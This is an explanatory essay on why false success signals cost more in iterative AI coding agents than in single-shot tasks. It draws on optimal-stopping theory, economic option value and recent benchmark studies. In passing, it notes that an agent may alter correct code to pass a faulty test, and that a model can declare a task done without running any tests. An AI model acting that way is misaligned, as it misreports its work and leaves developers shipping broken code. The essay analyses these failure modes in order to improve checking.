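# Why false success signals cost more in iterative agents than in single-shot tasks

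## Loops, completion signals and stopping rules

An iterative agent attempts a task, checks the result and tries again until a stopping rule ends the process. Most AI coding tools now work this way. A single-shot task allows only one attempt, after which whoever requested the work delivers or discards the result. Both can produce a false success, which is a signal that the task is done when the work is wrong or unfinished. In either case, a false success allows faulty work to be delivered, but in an iterative agent it also prevents further attempts, one of which might have fixed the mistake.

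The problem of deciding from imperfect evidence whether to stop is older than AI agents. Engineers face it when they run numerical solvers, researchers when they train models, and doctors when they monitor clinical trials.

### An agent that fixes a bug

Suppose a web application's login module fails three tests, and a developer asks an agent to fix it. Anthropic's *Agent loop*, a guide for developers who build on the company's coding tool Claude Code, follows a similar request through four turns. In the first, the model runs the test suite and gets three failures. In the second, it reads the source file and the test file. In the third, it edits the source and reruns the suite, and all three tests pass. In the fourth, it writes a short message saying the bug is fixed. The loop ends because that message doesn't include a request to run a tool. OpenAI's coding agent Codex ends its loop the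 same way, as Bolin (2026) explains in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*.

If the suite has no test for expired sessions, and the agent's edit lets users with an expired session stay logged in, the third turn's output and the closing message look the same as before. The loop ends at the same point, but the code now has a security hole.

By contrast, a model that answers once gets the bug report and the same two files, and returns a patch (a set of changes to the code). The developer runs the test suite and either merges the patch if the tests pass or discards it if they fail, without asking the model for another in either case.

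Even carefully written test suites often have gaps. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real software issues, each with tests that a patch must pass to count as a solution. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) strengthened those tests and reran the top 30 agents' patches against them. About one in five "solved" patches were wrong, and the best agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

### Signal, checker and rule

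A completion signal is whatever makes the loop treat the task as done. The checker is the test, person, program or model that produces the signal. In the login example, the checker is strictly the model rather than the test suite, because the loop ends on the model's closing message, which the model could write without running a single test. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* describes a Claude Code mode in which a second model makes this decision. The user states a goal, and each time the agent tries to stop, the second model checks the goal and sends the agent back to work until the goal is met or the turns run out.

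Macedo (2026), in *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent*, ranks checkers on a five-step ladder. At the top are deterministic checks, such as a program's exit code, followed by rules applied to the text, slow evidence from the field (a deployment, a customer's response), a model that scores the work against a rubric, and a human who approves it. Macedo read fifty published loop designs and found that 70% relied mainly on the top two steps and 22% on a model judge. That is encouraging, but a deterministic check can be repeatable and still wrong. The login suite, for example, gives the same wrong answer on expired sessions every time.

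The stopping rule determines, from the observations so far, whether the agent stops or continues. It is easy to confuse with the completion signal because in the simplest loops the first "done" ends the run. Real agents often continue after that signal. In *Done, But Still Working*, Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026) replayed recorded runs of coding agents and found that one model, Qwen3.6-27B, ran 18 more commands after its own tests first passed. In one of the two agent frameworks they used, it then submitted the patch it already had in 80–87% of those runs. They also compared two stopping rules on the same recordings, so the signals were identical and only the stopping point differed. One rule submits at the first passing test, and the other waits until the same patch has passed twice.

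A rule can also end a loop without a completion signal, usually because the agent has used up its turns or its money. With a limit of two turns, the login agent would have stopped before it edited anything. Claude Code returns an error in such cases. Macedo requires every loop to name its possible endings (success, nothing to do, blocked, stalled, exhausted) and never to count an error or a spent budget as success. A loop that doesn't do this can produce a false success even if no checker has made a mistake.

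A stopping rule can fail by ending the process too early, while further work is still worthwhile, or too late, after it no longer is. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) makes a similar distinction for coding agents that run into obstacles. Some hand the problem back before they have gathered enough evidence or tried to recover, and others keep working when the evidence already shows that they need outside help.

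### The four outcomes of a check

The work is either correct or wrong, and the signal is either "done" or "not done". That makes four cases.

| Work | Signal | What follows in a single-shot task | What follows in a loop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | "Done" | Correct work goes out | The loop ends and correct work goes out |
| Correct | "Not done" (false failure) | Good work goes in the bin | The agent tries again, and another check follows |
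| Wrong | "Not done" | Bad work goes in the bin | The agent tries again, and another check follows |
| Wrong | "Done" (false success) | Wrong work goes out | The loop ends, wrong work goes out, and the remaining attempts never happen |

In a single-shot task, a false success and a false failure are both final. In a loop, a "not done" signal leads to another check, which can correct a false failure. A "done" signal ends the checking, so nothing inside the loop can correct a false success. A user or reviewer may still notice the mistake, but by then the agent has handed over its work.

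Gu, De and colleagues (2026) encountered this in an experiment on programming problems in *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*. They showed a model how its program had failed on a few public tests and asked it to try again. Once a program passed the public tests, there were no errors left to feed back, so the chain of attempts could not continue, even though the program might still fail the private tests used to judge correctness.

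An agent can recover from a false failure, but it won't always do so. A false failure leads to at least one more attempt. If its cause is permanent, such as a test that requires behaviour nobody asked for, more attempts may not help, and the agent may even change good code to pass the bad test.

Both errors are common in practice. In *SWEPatchTest*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to write test suites for 619 software issues, then ran the suites on more than 82,000 patches that the benchmarks' official tests had already sorted into correct and incorrect. Suites from OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol rejected 88.6% of the wrong patches, the best figure among twelve agents, but accepted only 50.2% of the correct ones. Suites from Claude Opus 4.8 were more balanced, rejecting 74.1% of the wrong patches and accepting 76.5% of the correct ones. A developer who used the stricter suite to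 judge a single patch would often discard correct work. In a loop, the same strictness mostly leads to extra attempts, while the more lenient suite ends more runs on bad code.

One test suite can make both errors on the same task. In an issue from the web server Caddy, the requested fix had to let a global setting hold several network addresses. The official tests check the order of the addresses, but the generated suite did not, so it accepted a wrong patch. It also required an error message for an empty setting, so it rejected a correct patch. Lu and colleagues point out that the issue specifies neither behaviour. All such figures warrant some caution, because "correct" here means that a patch passes the official tests, which have gaps of their own.

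### Optimal stopping

Optimal stopping theory is the mathematics of deciding when to quit. Observations arrive in order, and at each step the decision maker compares the payoff of stopping now with the continuation value, which is the expected payoff of going on, net of costs. Thomas Ferguson's textbook *Optimal Stopping and Applications* defines the problem by a sequence of random observations whose joint distribution is known and a reward for stopping after each of them. The decision at any step may depend only on the observations so far. "Stop at the best patch the agent will ever write" is therefore not a stopping rule, because following it requires knowing what later patches will be like.

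In *Knowing When to Stop*, Hill (2009) describes a game in which a player may roll a die up to five times, stop after any roll, and win the number showing. The best stopping rule can be found by working backwards from the last roll. A single roll is worth 3.5 on average, so a player with one roll left should keep a 4, 5 or 6 and otherwise roll again. That makes a two-roll game worth 4.25, so a player with two rolls left should keep only a 5 or 6. The same steps give about 4.67 for three rolls, 4.94 for four and a little over 5.1 for the full game.

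Suppose the player in the die game mistakes a 2 for a 6 on the first roll. She stops and collects 2, giving up four more rolls that would have earned her 4.94 on average. In a game with only one roll, she loses nothing by the same mistake, because she would collect 2 anyway. If she mistakes a 6 for a 2 on the first roll of the longer game, she rolls again and loses about 1.06 on average.

An agent is in a worse position than this player because it sees only a checker's result, not the number on the die. When the true reward is hidden, *Optimal Stopping and Applications* replaces it with its expected value given the observations so far. For the login agent, the expected reward for stopping after three passing tests is an average over patches that are correct and patches that pass but are wrong. A rule that treats the passing suite as proof of a correct patch overestimates that reward.

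The theory grew out of statistics. During the Second World War, Abraham Wald developed sequential analysis, in which the data collected so far determine whether to collect more. He published his test for choosing between two hypotheses in 1945. J. L. Snell separated the stopping problem from its statistical setting in 1952. The best-known puzzle in the field, the secretary problem, became popular around 1960. An employer interviews applicants in random order, must accept or reject each one on the spot, and wants to hire the best. With 100 applicants, the best plan is to reject the first 37 and then accept the next one who is better than all the previous ones. This plan succeeds about 37% of the time.

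An exercise in the same textbook is closer to the case of the login agent. A manuscript contains an unknown number of misprints. Each proofreading costs a fixed amount and finds each remaining misprint with some probability, and each misprint that gets printed also has a cost. The problem is to decide when to stop proofreading. The textbook notes that the same problem arises in software testing.

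### Keeping the best result, and starting afresh

The employer in the secretary problem can never call back a rejected applicant, but some other stopping problems allow a return to earlier options. *Optimal Stopping and Applications* describes a house owner who receives one offer a day and pays *c* for each day of waiting. If old offers lapse, stopping on day *n* brings in that day's offer minus *nc*. If they stay open, it brings in the highest offer so far minus *nc*, so waiting risks only the daily cost.

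For an agent, the counterpart of an open offer is keep-best, which means storing the best result so far so that it isn't lost if the agent continues. Tools often already have the features needed for this. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* explains that the tool takes a snapshot of each file before editing it, so a user can return to an earlier state, though it cannot undo changes to a remote database or a deployment.

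In *Termination Lag*, Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026) saved the code after every step of many coding runs and later tested each distinct version. Among the runs that reached a correct patch at some point, 61–96% kept it correct to the end, depending on the model and the benchmark. In 1–8%, the agent later broke the patch and finished with wrong code. Keep-best could rescue those runs, but only if the checker that ranks the versions can tell which one was correct. The login suite can't do this for expired sessions, because a patch that handles them and a patch that ignores them both score three out of three.

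How much damage later work can do depends on whether the agent makes a fresh attempt, which starts from the original task and ignores earlier results, or a revision, which starts from the existing work. The usual way to combine fresh attempts with a keep-best rule is best-of-N sampling, which Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, describe as running many independent agents and keeping the best result.

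Gu and colleagues compared chains of attempts, in which the model sees its earlier answers, with fresh attempts on competition mathematics and programming problems. With the same number of solutions from each method, fresh attempts did better overall. They mainly attribute this to the model exploring less when it can see its old answer. In one chain of eight programs by Gemini 2.5 Pro, the fifth, seventh and eighth contained the same code. Some chains also turned correct programs into incorrect ones, and picking the best program from the whole chain narrowed the gap but did not close it. *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning* (2026) also found an advantage for fresh attempts in competitive programming, but it expressly does not extend the finding to software engineering, where an agent learns a good deal by exploring the code.

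Bug-fixing agents mostly revise their earlier work instead of starting over. The login agent's second edit, for example, changes the file its first edit produced. After a false failure, a revision therefore starts from correct work and stays correct unless the new edit breaks it. A fresh attempt would have only its ordinary chance of success, and the correct patch would be lost unless someone had stored it.

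## What a false success costs in one attempt and in a loop

A false success makes an agent lose attempts worth *V*, the continuation value. Under simple assumptions, the loss from a false success is therefore exactly *V* larger in a loop than in a single-shot task. This calculation is original, though published results confirm parts of it.

### The value of letting the loop run

Working backwards through the die game was one use of the Bellman equation, which calculates the value of continuing by assuming the best choice at every later step. *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2026) applies the equation to language models that keep rewriting a program to make it more efficient. After each round, a test suite scores the new program, and the loop keeps the best one so far. The reward for stopping is proportional to the score, and another round costs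 between a quarter of a cent and one cent, depending on the model. The loop should stop as soon as the reward for the current score is at least as large as the value of continuing.

Hammar and colleagues treat the score as the truth, which rules out false successes. Five numbers describe a loop with a fallible checker. An attempt is correct with probability *p*. The checker accepts a correct attempt with probability *t* and a wrong one with probability *f*. Delivering correct work is worth 1, delivering wrong work does harm *h*, and each attempt costs *c*. Suppose also that attempts are independent, the loop stops when the checker first accepts an attempt, and delivering nothing is worth 0.

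One more attempt can then end in three ways. With probability *pt*, the checker accepts correct work, which pays 1. With probability (1 − *p*)*f*, it accepts wrong work, which pays −*h*. Otherwise the signal is "not done", and the loop is back where it started, with the same value *V* ahead of it. Adding these up and subtracting the cost of the attempt gives

*V* = *pt* − (1 − *p*)*fh* − *c* + [1 − *pt* − (1 − *p*)*f*] *V*

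and solving for *V* gives

*V* = (*pt* − (1 − *p*)*fh* − *c*) / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

The numerator is the expected gain from one attempt, and the denominator is the chance that an attempt ends the loop.

Suppose an agent gets 30% of attempts right (*p* = 0.3), and its checker accepts 90% of correct attempts and 10% of wrong ones (*t* = 0.9, *f* = 0.1). Wrong work does as much harm as correct work does good (*h* = 1), and each attempt costs 2% of the value of correct work (*c* = 0.02). Each attempt then has a 0.27 chance of ending the loop with correct work and a 0.07 chance of ending it with wrong work. The expected gain per attempt is 0.27 − 0.07 − 0.02 = 0.18 and the chance of ending is 0.34, so *V* is 0.18 / 0.34, or about 0.53.

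*Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) includes a result that leads to the same number. When an agent retries until its checker accepts, the share of accepted work that is wrong equals the chance that an attempt is both wrong and accepted, divided by the chance that an attempt is accepted. Here that is 0.07 / 0.34, or 20.6%. The average number of attempts is one divided by the chance of acceptance, or about 2.9, for a total cost of 0.059. The loop therefore earns 0.794 − 0.206 − 0.059 = 0.529.

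### The price of each error

The loss from an error is the payoff the agent would have received with a correct signal minus the payoff it received. In a single-shot task, a false success leads the agent to deliver wrong work, for a payoff of −*h*. With a correct signal, it would have discarded the work for a payoff of 0, so the loss is *h*. A false failure leads the agent to discard correct work, for a loss of 1.

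In a loop, a correct "not done" leads to more attempts, which are worth *V*. A false success reduces that value from *V* to −*h*, a loss of *V* + *h*, while a false failure reduces the value of a correct success from 1 to *V*, a loss of only 1 − *V*.

| Error | Cost in a single-shot task | Cost in a loop | In the example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False success | *h* | *V* + *h* | 1 in one attempt, 1.53 in the loop |
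| False failure | 1 | 1 − *V* | 1 in one attempt, 0.47 in the loop |

So the loop increases the loss from a false success by *V* and reduces the loss from a false failure by the same amount. The two losses are equal in a single attempt, but in the loop the loss from a false success is more than three times as large.

In the example, the loop is still worth more than a single checked attempt, at 0.53 against 0.18, even with its false successes included. A false success costs more in the loop because there is more to lose. For the same reason, each false success costs more as agents improve. If the agent got six attempts in ten right, with everything else unchanged, *V* would be 0.83, a false success would cost 1.83, and the opposite error would cost 0.17. False successes would also be rarer, so the total loss need not grow.

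### When the false failure is the worse error

In the loop, a false success is worse than a false failure if *V* + *h* is greater than 1 − *V*, or equivalently if *V* is greater than (1 − *h*)/2. Any positive *V* is enough if wrong work does at least as much harm as correct work does good. The condition is hard to meet only when *h* is small.

When *h* = 0.2, wrong work is little more than a nuisance. In a single-shot task, a false failure is then the worse error, with a loss of 1 against 0.2 for a false success. In the loop, *V* rises to 0.69 because the occasional wrong delivery matters less, and the false success becomes the worse error, with a loss of 0.89 against 0.31. If the agent in the same loop is weak, with *p* = 0.05, *V* drops to 0.04, and the loss is 0.24 for a false success and 0.96 for a false failure. Correct attempts are then so rare that losing one is far worse than delivering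 mildly wrong work.

With *p* = 0.05 and *h* back at 1, the formula gives *V* = −0.5. Each attempt is about twice as likely to end in accepted wrong work as in accepted correct work. An agent that is free to give up should not run this loop. Giving up makes its continuation value 0, so a false success costs 1, the same as in a single-shot task. For an agent that has to keep going until it gets a "done", a false success costs only 0.5, because the outcomes ahead are mostly bad, while a false failure costs 1.5. With the example's other numbers, the loop is worth running once the agent gets more than 12% of its attempts right.

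Large harm has a similar effect. In the original example, *V* turns negative once wrong work does about 3.6 times as much harm as correct work does good. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found this pattern with real models in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They had models write 200 programs for each task in HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. They used the benchmark's ordinary tests as the checker and a much larger suite to determine which accepted programs were correct. When a wrong program did four times as much harm as a correct one did good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models, even with no penalty for making more attempts. When the harm was high enough, the best number of attempts was zero.

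The example's checker is also better than some real ones. In *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026), a final verifier checking agents' work on retail tasks rejected 83 of 137 wrong episodes and 16 of 92 correct ones, which makes *p* about 0.40, *t* about 0.83 and *f* about 0.39. If an agent could retry after every rejection with the same odds each time, and *h* and *c* were 1 and 0.02 as before, *V* would be only 0.13. A false success would cost 1.13 and a false failure 0.87. On the paper's smaller set of 58 airline episodes, the same calculation gives *V* = −0.28, so the loop isn't worth running. The agent was right less often there, and the verifier rejected 7 of its 17 correct episodes.

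A false failure can also cost more than the formula suggests, because 1 − *V* assumes that the checker might accept the next correct attempt. Stroebl and colleagues consider false failures less of a problem than false successes because the agent can just generate more solutions. They concede that a checker could reject every correct solution but weren't sure whether this happens in practice. The Caddy suite described earlier nearly did this, since it would reject any correct patch that lacked an error message nobody had asked for. If *t* is 0 on a task, the loop can only end in wrong work or in giving up. An agent that gives up loses 1, the same as in a single-shot task. One that isn't allowed to give up has *V* = −1.29, so its false failure costs 2.29, more than any error in the original example.

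### A shrinking budget

So far we have assumed that the loop has no limit on attempts. Real agents have a limit on turns or money, and *V* shrinks as they approach it. With one attempt left, *V* is the expected gain from that attempt, 0.18. With two left, the agent has a 66% chance of still being in the loop for the second, so *V* is 0.18 + 0.66 × 0.18, or about 0.30. Repeating this calculation for the original example gives the values below.

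| Attempts left | *V* | Cost of a false success | Cost of a false failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 1.18 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.38 | 1.38 | 0.62 |
| 5 | 0.46 | 1.46 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 1.52 | 0.48 |
| No limit | 0.53 | 1.53 | 0.47 |

With *n* attempts left, *V* is its unlimited value multiplied by 1 − 0.66ⁿ, where 0.66 is the chance that an attempt doesn't end the loop. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) derives the same factor for the chance of submitting a correct answer from a fixed number of samples. The top row of the table is the single-shot case, because a false success on the last permitted attempt does only its direct harm. With five attempts left, a false success already carries most of the extra cost it would have in an unlimited loop.

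When wrong work does little harm, which error is worse can depend on how many attempts remain. With *h* = 0.2 and three attempts left, a false success costs 0.69 and a false failure 0.51. With two left, a false success costs 0.59 and a false failure 0.61, so the false failure is slightly worse.

*V* can also fall when there is no limit on attempts, because a failed attempt is evidence that the task is hard. The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, so it ignores this effect. Stroebl and colleagues include it in a small model with numbers taken from Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. In it, 58% of tasks are easy, and the language model gets them right 87% of the time. The rest are hard, and it gets them right 13% of the time. The checker accepts every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones.

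With these numbers, *h* = 1 and free attempts, *V* would be 0.67 if every task were of average difficulty. But one wrong attempt lowers the chance that the task is easy from 58% to 17%. The best plan is then to try once more and give up if that fails, which is worth only 0.07. So the loss from a false success on the first attempt is 1.07 rather than 1.67. After a second wrong attempt, the chance that the task is easy is 3%, and continuing is worth nothing. Using an average success rate can therefore badly overstate the loss, at least for an agent whose attempts are fresh samples. A revising agent may learn from its failures and improve its next attempt, in which case *V* falls more slowly or even rises.

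The number of rounds left doesn't always affect when to stop. In the die game, a player becomes less choosy as the rolls run out. But in the program-rewriting problem, Hammar and colleagues show that the best rule uses the same threshold score in every round before the last. Their loop keeps its best program, and the expected improvement shrinks as the score rises. If one more round isn't worth running at the current score, having ten more available doesn't change that.

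The harm from a checker's mistake still depends on when it happens. Across 50 tasks and three models, most of the improvement came in the first three or four of ten rounds. A falsely high score in the first round would cut off nearly all of that improvement, while one in the eighth round would cut off very little.

### Irreversible decisions in economics

Economists have studied a similar loss since the 1970s. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop wild land when development is permanent and its consequences are uncertain. If better information will arrive later, waiting is worth more than a comparison of today's expected values would suggest. Arrow and Fisher called the difference quasi-option value. Claude Henry published a related argument the same year.

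The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, explains the idea with a forest that could become farmland. Suppose the farmland is certain to be worth 60, and the forest is equally likely to be worth 100 or nothing. Someone who has to decide today would clear the forest, since 60 is more than its average value of 50. Someone who can wait at no cost until the forest's value is known would keep it if it is worth 100 and clear it if it is worth nothing, for an average of 80. The quasi-option value is the 20 gained by waiting. Waiting would add nothing without the new information, a point Fisher (1997) also stresses in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*.

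An agent that delivers its work gives up the chance to learn from later attempts and checks, just as clearing a forest rules out deciding later to keep it. An agent that continues can still stop one round later. The OECD chapter quotes Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's book on investment, which treats "lost option value" as a cost of investing. The extra loss from a false success is of the same kind, but the agent doesn't know it is losing anything.

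*What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) splits the value of postponing a decision into quasi-option value, which is what learning adds, and simple option value, which is what the chance to act later would be worth without new information. In the original example, an agent without a checker would have to deliver its next attempt blind, for an expected payoff of 0.3 − 0.7 − 0.02 = −0.42, so it would do better to give up. All 0.53 of *V* is therefore quasi-option value. For an agent that is right 90% of the time, *V* is 0.95, but a blind attempt is already worth 0.78, so learning adds only 0.17. A false success therefore deprives a strong agent mostly of the chance to do the work again, while a weak agent loses the checking that made its work worth delivering.

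An agent should sometimes stop even though stopping is irreversible. Fisher and Hanemann, defending the 1974 result, quote Arrow and Fisher's remark that irreversibility only reduces the benefits of an action, which one then weighs against the costs as usual. In Traeger's version of the rule, acting now makes sense if its expected payoff is larger than both kinds of option value together. The agent in the example passes this test. Work that has received a "done" is correct 79% of the time, so delivering it is worth 0.59 on average, slightly more than the 0.53 from carrying on. Another attempt would cost something, and the next "done" would be no more reliable. Given what it can observe, the agent is right to stop, but it still loses 1.53 whenever the signal is false. Only better evidence could change its decision.

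The economists' argument has an important exception when only development can produce the missing information. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, distinguish this case from one where information arrives independently of the decision. An oil company, for example, may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is oil, so the prospect of learning favours some development now. Similarly, if a software bug appears only under real traffic, an agent could revise the code for days without finding it, and a limited release would reveal more than another round of tests. Fisher and Hanemann thought independent learning was the more common case for environmental decisions. For agents, the case for an early release depends on the task and on whether someone can withdraw the release once the problem appears.

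### Reviewers behind a single answer

One objection is that a person is often available to fix a single-shot answer. Suppose a model writes one patch, and a developer repairs it whenever the tests fail. Her repair is worth 0.5 after allowing for her time. If the tests wrongly pass, she merges the patch without reading it, which costs the harm of 1 plus the 0.5 that her repair would have been worth. If the tests wrongly fail, the cost is only 0.5, because she can recover half the value of the discarded patch. These costs are almost the same as in the loop, although the model made only one attempt.

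The objection is right. The loop formula applies to any process that would have followed a "not done", with *V* replaced by that process's value. A task with such a developer isn't single-shot under the strict definition, because the work gets another try. The number of times a model runs matters less than whether anything would have corrected the work after a rejection, and whether the false success prevents that correction.

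A reviewer can also check a loop's work after the agent has declared it done. Suppose that in the original example a reviewer catches half of all false successes and sends the agent back to work, never rejects correct work, and costs nothing. The value of the loop rises to 0.70, because later false successes are less dangerous too. A false success now costs 0.85 on average, compared with 1.53 without the reviewer and 1 in an unreviewed single attempt. If the reviewer catches every false success, the only cost is the delay.

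Many automated loops have room for a second check of this kind. *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* (Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut, 2026) describes the usual checker as a substitute for a source of truth that takes more resources to consult. The damage from a false success depends heavily on whether anyone consults that source after the checker passes a result. But the reviewer doing the second check can also fail. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) describes a method for economic theory in which an AI verifier attacks proposed results and a human sorts its real objections from its spurious ones. The paper lists that human sorting as a possible point of failure, with an unmeasured error rate. And if the proposer and the verifier both accept a flawed lemma, the human never receives an objection to it.

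### Checkers that repeat their mistakes

A second objection concerns the word "independent". *V* assumes that later rounds bring new information, but a checker with a fixed blind spot provides none about the flaw it misses. *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (2026) notes that a deterministic verifier gives no new observations when it checks the same plan twice. Checking a new patch doesn't help either if the patch mishandles expired sessions in the same way, because the login suite will pass it too.

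This can remove the extra cost of a false success altogether. The example's *f* of 0.1 might be an average over two kinds of task, with the suite catching every wrong attempt on nine tasks in ten and missing the flaw every time on the tenth. All the false successes would then be on the second kind, where *f* is 1 and *V* is −0.46. Even if an agent somehow got past its first false success there, it would most likely reach another, so continuing with the same suite would be worse than giving up. The average *V* of 0.53 is not a useful guide to these tasks.

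Real checkers fall somewhere between this case and full independence. Iyengar reports that a third of wrong answers on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, fooled at least six of eight AI judges, so even a new judge often repeats the old mistake. Continuing is also more useful when a later step can expose an earlier error, but that isn't always possible. Zhao and colleagues construct multi-step tasks in which a wrong step leads to states that look just like correct ones, so no later step reveals the mistake.

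The loss from stopping on a blind spot therefore depends on what would have happened instead. Another round with the same suite would have been worth 0. If the developer had added a test for expired sessions, the suite would have caught every wrong attempt on that task too. That would make *f* 0 and *V* 0.93, so the loss from the false success is 1.93 compared with that loop.

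## Why repeated checking lets more false successes through

Each false success in a loop loses *V* + *h*, so the total loss also depends on how often false successes happen. Wrong work has one chance to pass the checker in a single attempt, but in a loop it gets another chance after every "not done", until an attempt passes or the budget runs out.

### The precision ceiling

Let *a* be the chance that an attempt is correct and the checker accepts it, and *s* the chance that the checker accepts it at all:

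*a* = *pt*

*s* = *pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*

A loop delivers correct work on attempt *k* if the checker rejects the first *k* − 1 attempts and then accepts a correct one, which has probability (1 − *s*)ᵏ⁻¹*a*. Adding this up over *N* attempts gives a formula that Iyengar published in October 2026 for the chance of success:

*S* = (*a*/*s*)(1 − (1 − *s*)ᴺ)

The ratio *a*/*s* is the share of passing work that is correct, and the second factor is the chance that at least one of *N* attempts passes. As *N* grows, the second factor approaches 1, so *S* approaches *a*/*s*. This limit is the precision ceiling, and more attempts with the same checker cannot raise success above it.

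Iyengar's formula was written for a slightly different procedure, in which a model produces *N* answers at once and the system submits a random one from those that pass. The proof turns this batch into a loop by giving each answer a random arrival time and taking the first passing answer to arrive. Both procedures therefore have the same chance of success, but the loop can stop without using its remaining attempts. In Iyengar's simulations on programming problems, stopping at the first accepted program matched the success of the full batch and used 5–25% less of the budget.

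In the running example (*p* = 0.3, *t* = 0.9, *f* = 0.1), *a* is 0.27 and *s* is 0.34, so the ceiling is 79%. The table gives the rounded share of tasks that end in each way.

| Attempts allowed | Correct work delivered | False success | Nothing delivered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 27% | 7% | 66% |
| 3 | 57% | 15% | 29% |
| 5 | 69% | 18% | 13% |
| 10 | 78% | 20% | 2% |
| No limit | 79% | 21% | 0% |

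An unlimited loop delivers more correct work than a single attempt, but also more false successes. Out of 100 tasks, a single attempt leaves 66 with nothing delivered. The loop turns about 52 of those into correct work and about 14 into wrong work that looks finished. If wrong work does as much harm as correct work does good, the loop is still better overall.

Each "done" is as reliable on the tenth attempt as on the first, since 20.6% of accepted work is wrong at every row of the table. False successes become more common only because more tasks end in a "done". (Repeated looks at accumulating data cause a related problem in clinical trials.)

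The ceiling is hard to see after only a few attempts. Success would be 27% after one attempt, 61% after three and 96% after ten if *f* were 0 and everything else stayed the same. With the real checker, it is 27%, 57% and 78%, so a trial run with three attempts per task would make the checker look nearly perfect. Iyengar used a simulated checker and real model answers to test how much this can distort a forecast. A power law fitted to 32 answers per task kept predicting growth and was off by 7.6 percentage points on average over horizons up to 8,192 answers, compared with 1.9 for the formula.

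### How false failures lead to false successes

The ceiling is easiest to understand as odds. Among accepted attempts, the odds of correct to wrong work are

*p*/(1 − *p*) × *t*/*f*

In the example, this is 3/7 × 9, or 27 to 7. So for a given task, the checker affects the ceiling only through the ratio *t*/*f*.

Halving *f* to 0.05 doubles the ratio and raises the ceiling to 89%. Halving *t* to 0.45 lowers the ceiling to 66%, even though the checker is no more likely to accept wrong work. The ceiling falls because the loop now runs for 4.9 attempts on average instead of 2.9. Each attempt has a 7% chance of a false success, so the share of tasks that end in one rises from 21% to 34%.

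In a single-shot task, halving *t* would discard more correct work but leave the false-success rate at 7%. In a loop, the agent tries again after its correct work is rejected, and each new attempt is another chance of a false success. The loss from a false failure given in the previous section, 1 − *V*, already includes this risk.

If a stricter checker halves both *t* and *f*, the ceiling stays at 79% and the loop takes twice as many attempts to reach it. A stricter checker raises the ceiling only when it removes a larger fraction of the wrong acceptances than of the correct ones.

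In *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025) measure a checker's quality by *t* − *f*, known as Youden's index. Their formula for how far the loop falls short of perfect accuracy also divides by *s*, which depends on *t* and *f*, so the index alone doesn't determine the ceiling. A checker with *t* = 0.81 and *f* = 0.01 has the same index as the one in the example, 0.8, but its ceiling is 97%. The index is most useful at zero, where the checker accepts correct and wrong work equally often. The ceiling is then *p*, so the loop is no more accurate than one unchecked attempt.

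The ratio also helps compare the generated test suites that Lu and colleagues measured. The strict suites from GPT-5.6-sol had a *t*/*f* of about 4.4, and the more lenient suites from Claude Opus 4.8 had about 3.0. For an agent with *p* = 0.3 and independent errors, the ceilings are 65% and 56%. The agent would need an average of 4.3 attempts to pass a strict suite and 2.4 to pass a lenient one, so with only one or two attempts, it would deliver more correct work using the lenient suites.

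Iyengar found this dependence on the budget with a real coding agent. The agent made 22 attempts at each of 492 issues from SWE-bench Verified, and a language model scored every patch. With a single attempt, discarding patches that scored below 0.5 cut the share of issues solved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because it rejected correct patches and the agent couldn't try again. The policy that solved the most issues used no checker for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two, and a stricter one for four or more. Counting only solved issues treats a wrong patch and no patch as equally bad, so if wrong patches do additional harm, some checking could be worthwhile even for one attempt.

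The ceiling applies to a checker that only accepts or rejects. When the checker gives scores, an agent can generate many answers and submit the highest-scoring one. Its accuracy depends on how often the top-scoring answers are correct, which can be higher or lower than the average for accepted answers. Iyengar found both outcomes. Choosing the answer with the highest combined score from a set of checkers gave 86–93% accuracy on MATH-500, compared with about 81% for accepting or rejecting with model judges. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it gave about 43%, below the 46–49% from a single judge call.

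### Hard tasks and the best number of attempts

With the same checker, the ceiling is 93% for tasks the agent gets right 60% of the time and 32% for tasks it gets right 5% of the time. On the hard tasks, about two out of three "done" signals are false because the checker accepts the same share of wrong attempts but is given far more of them.

Most workloads mix easy and hard tasks. Easy tasks tend to pass in the first attempt or two, so the tasks still in the loop after that are mostly hard. A "done" on the fifth attempt is therefore less reliable than a "done" on the first, even if the agent and the checker haven't changed.

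Stroebl and colleagues identified this effect in 2024. In their HumanEval experiment, they assumed that a user would try up to *K* of a model's 200 programs and stop at the first one that passed the ordinary tests. A correct program scored 1, a wrong one that passed scored 0, −1, −2, −4 or −8, depending on the assumed cost-benefit ratio, and finding no passing program scored 0. They shuffled the programs 1,000 times and averaged the results for each *K* up to 200.

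When wrong programs were penalized, reward peaked at a finite number of attempts, often fewer than ten, even with no penalty for computation. One wrong program that a user would have received was supposed to return only the positive numbers in a list, but it also converted each number to an integer. The ordinary tests did not reveal the error because they contained only integers.

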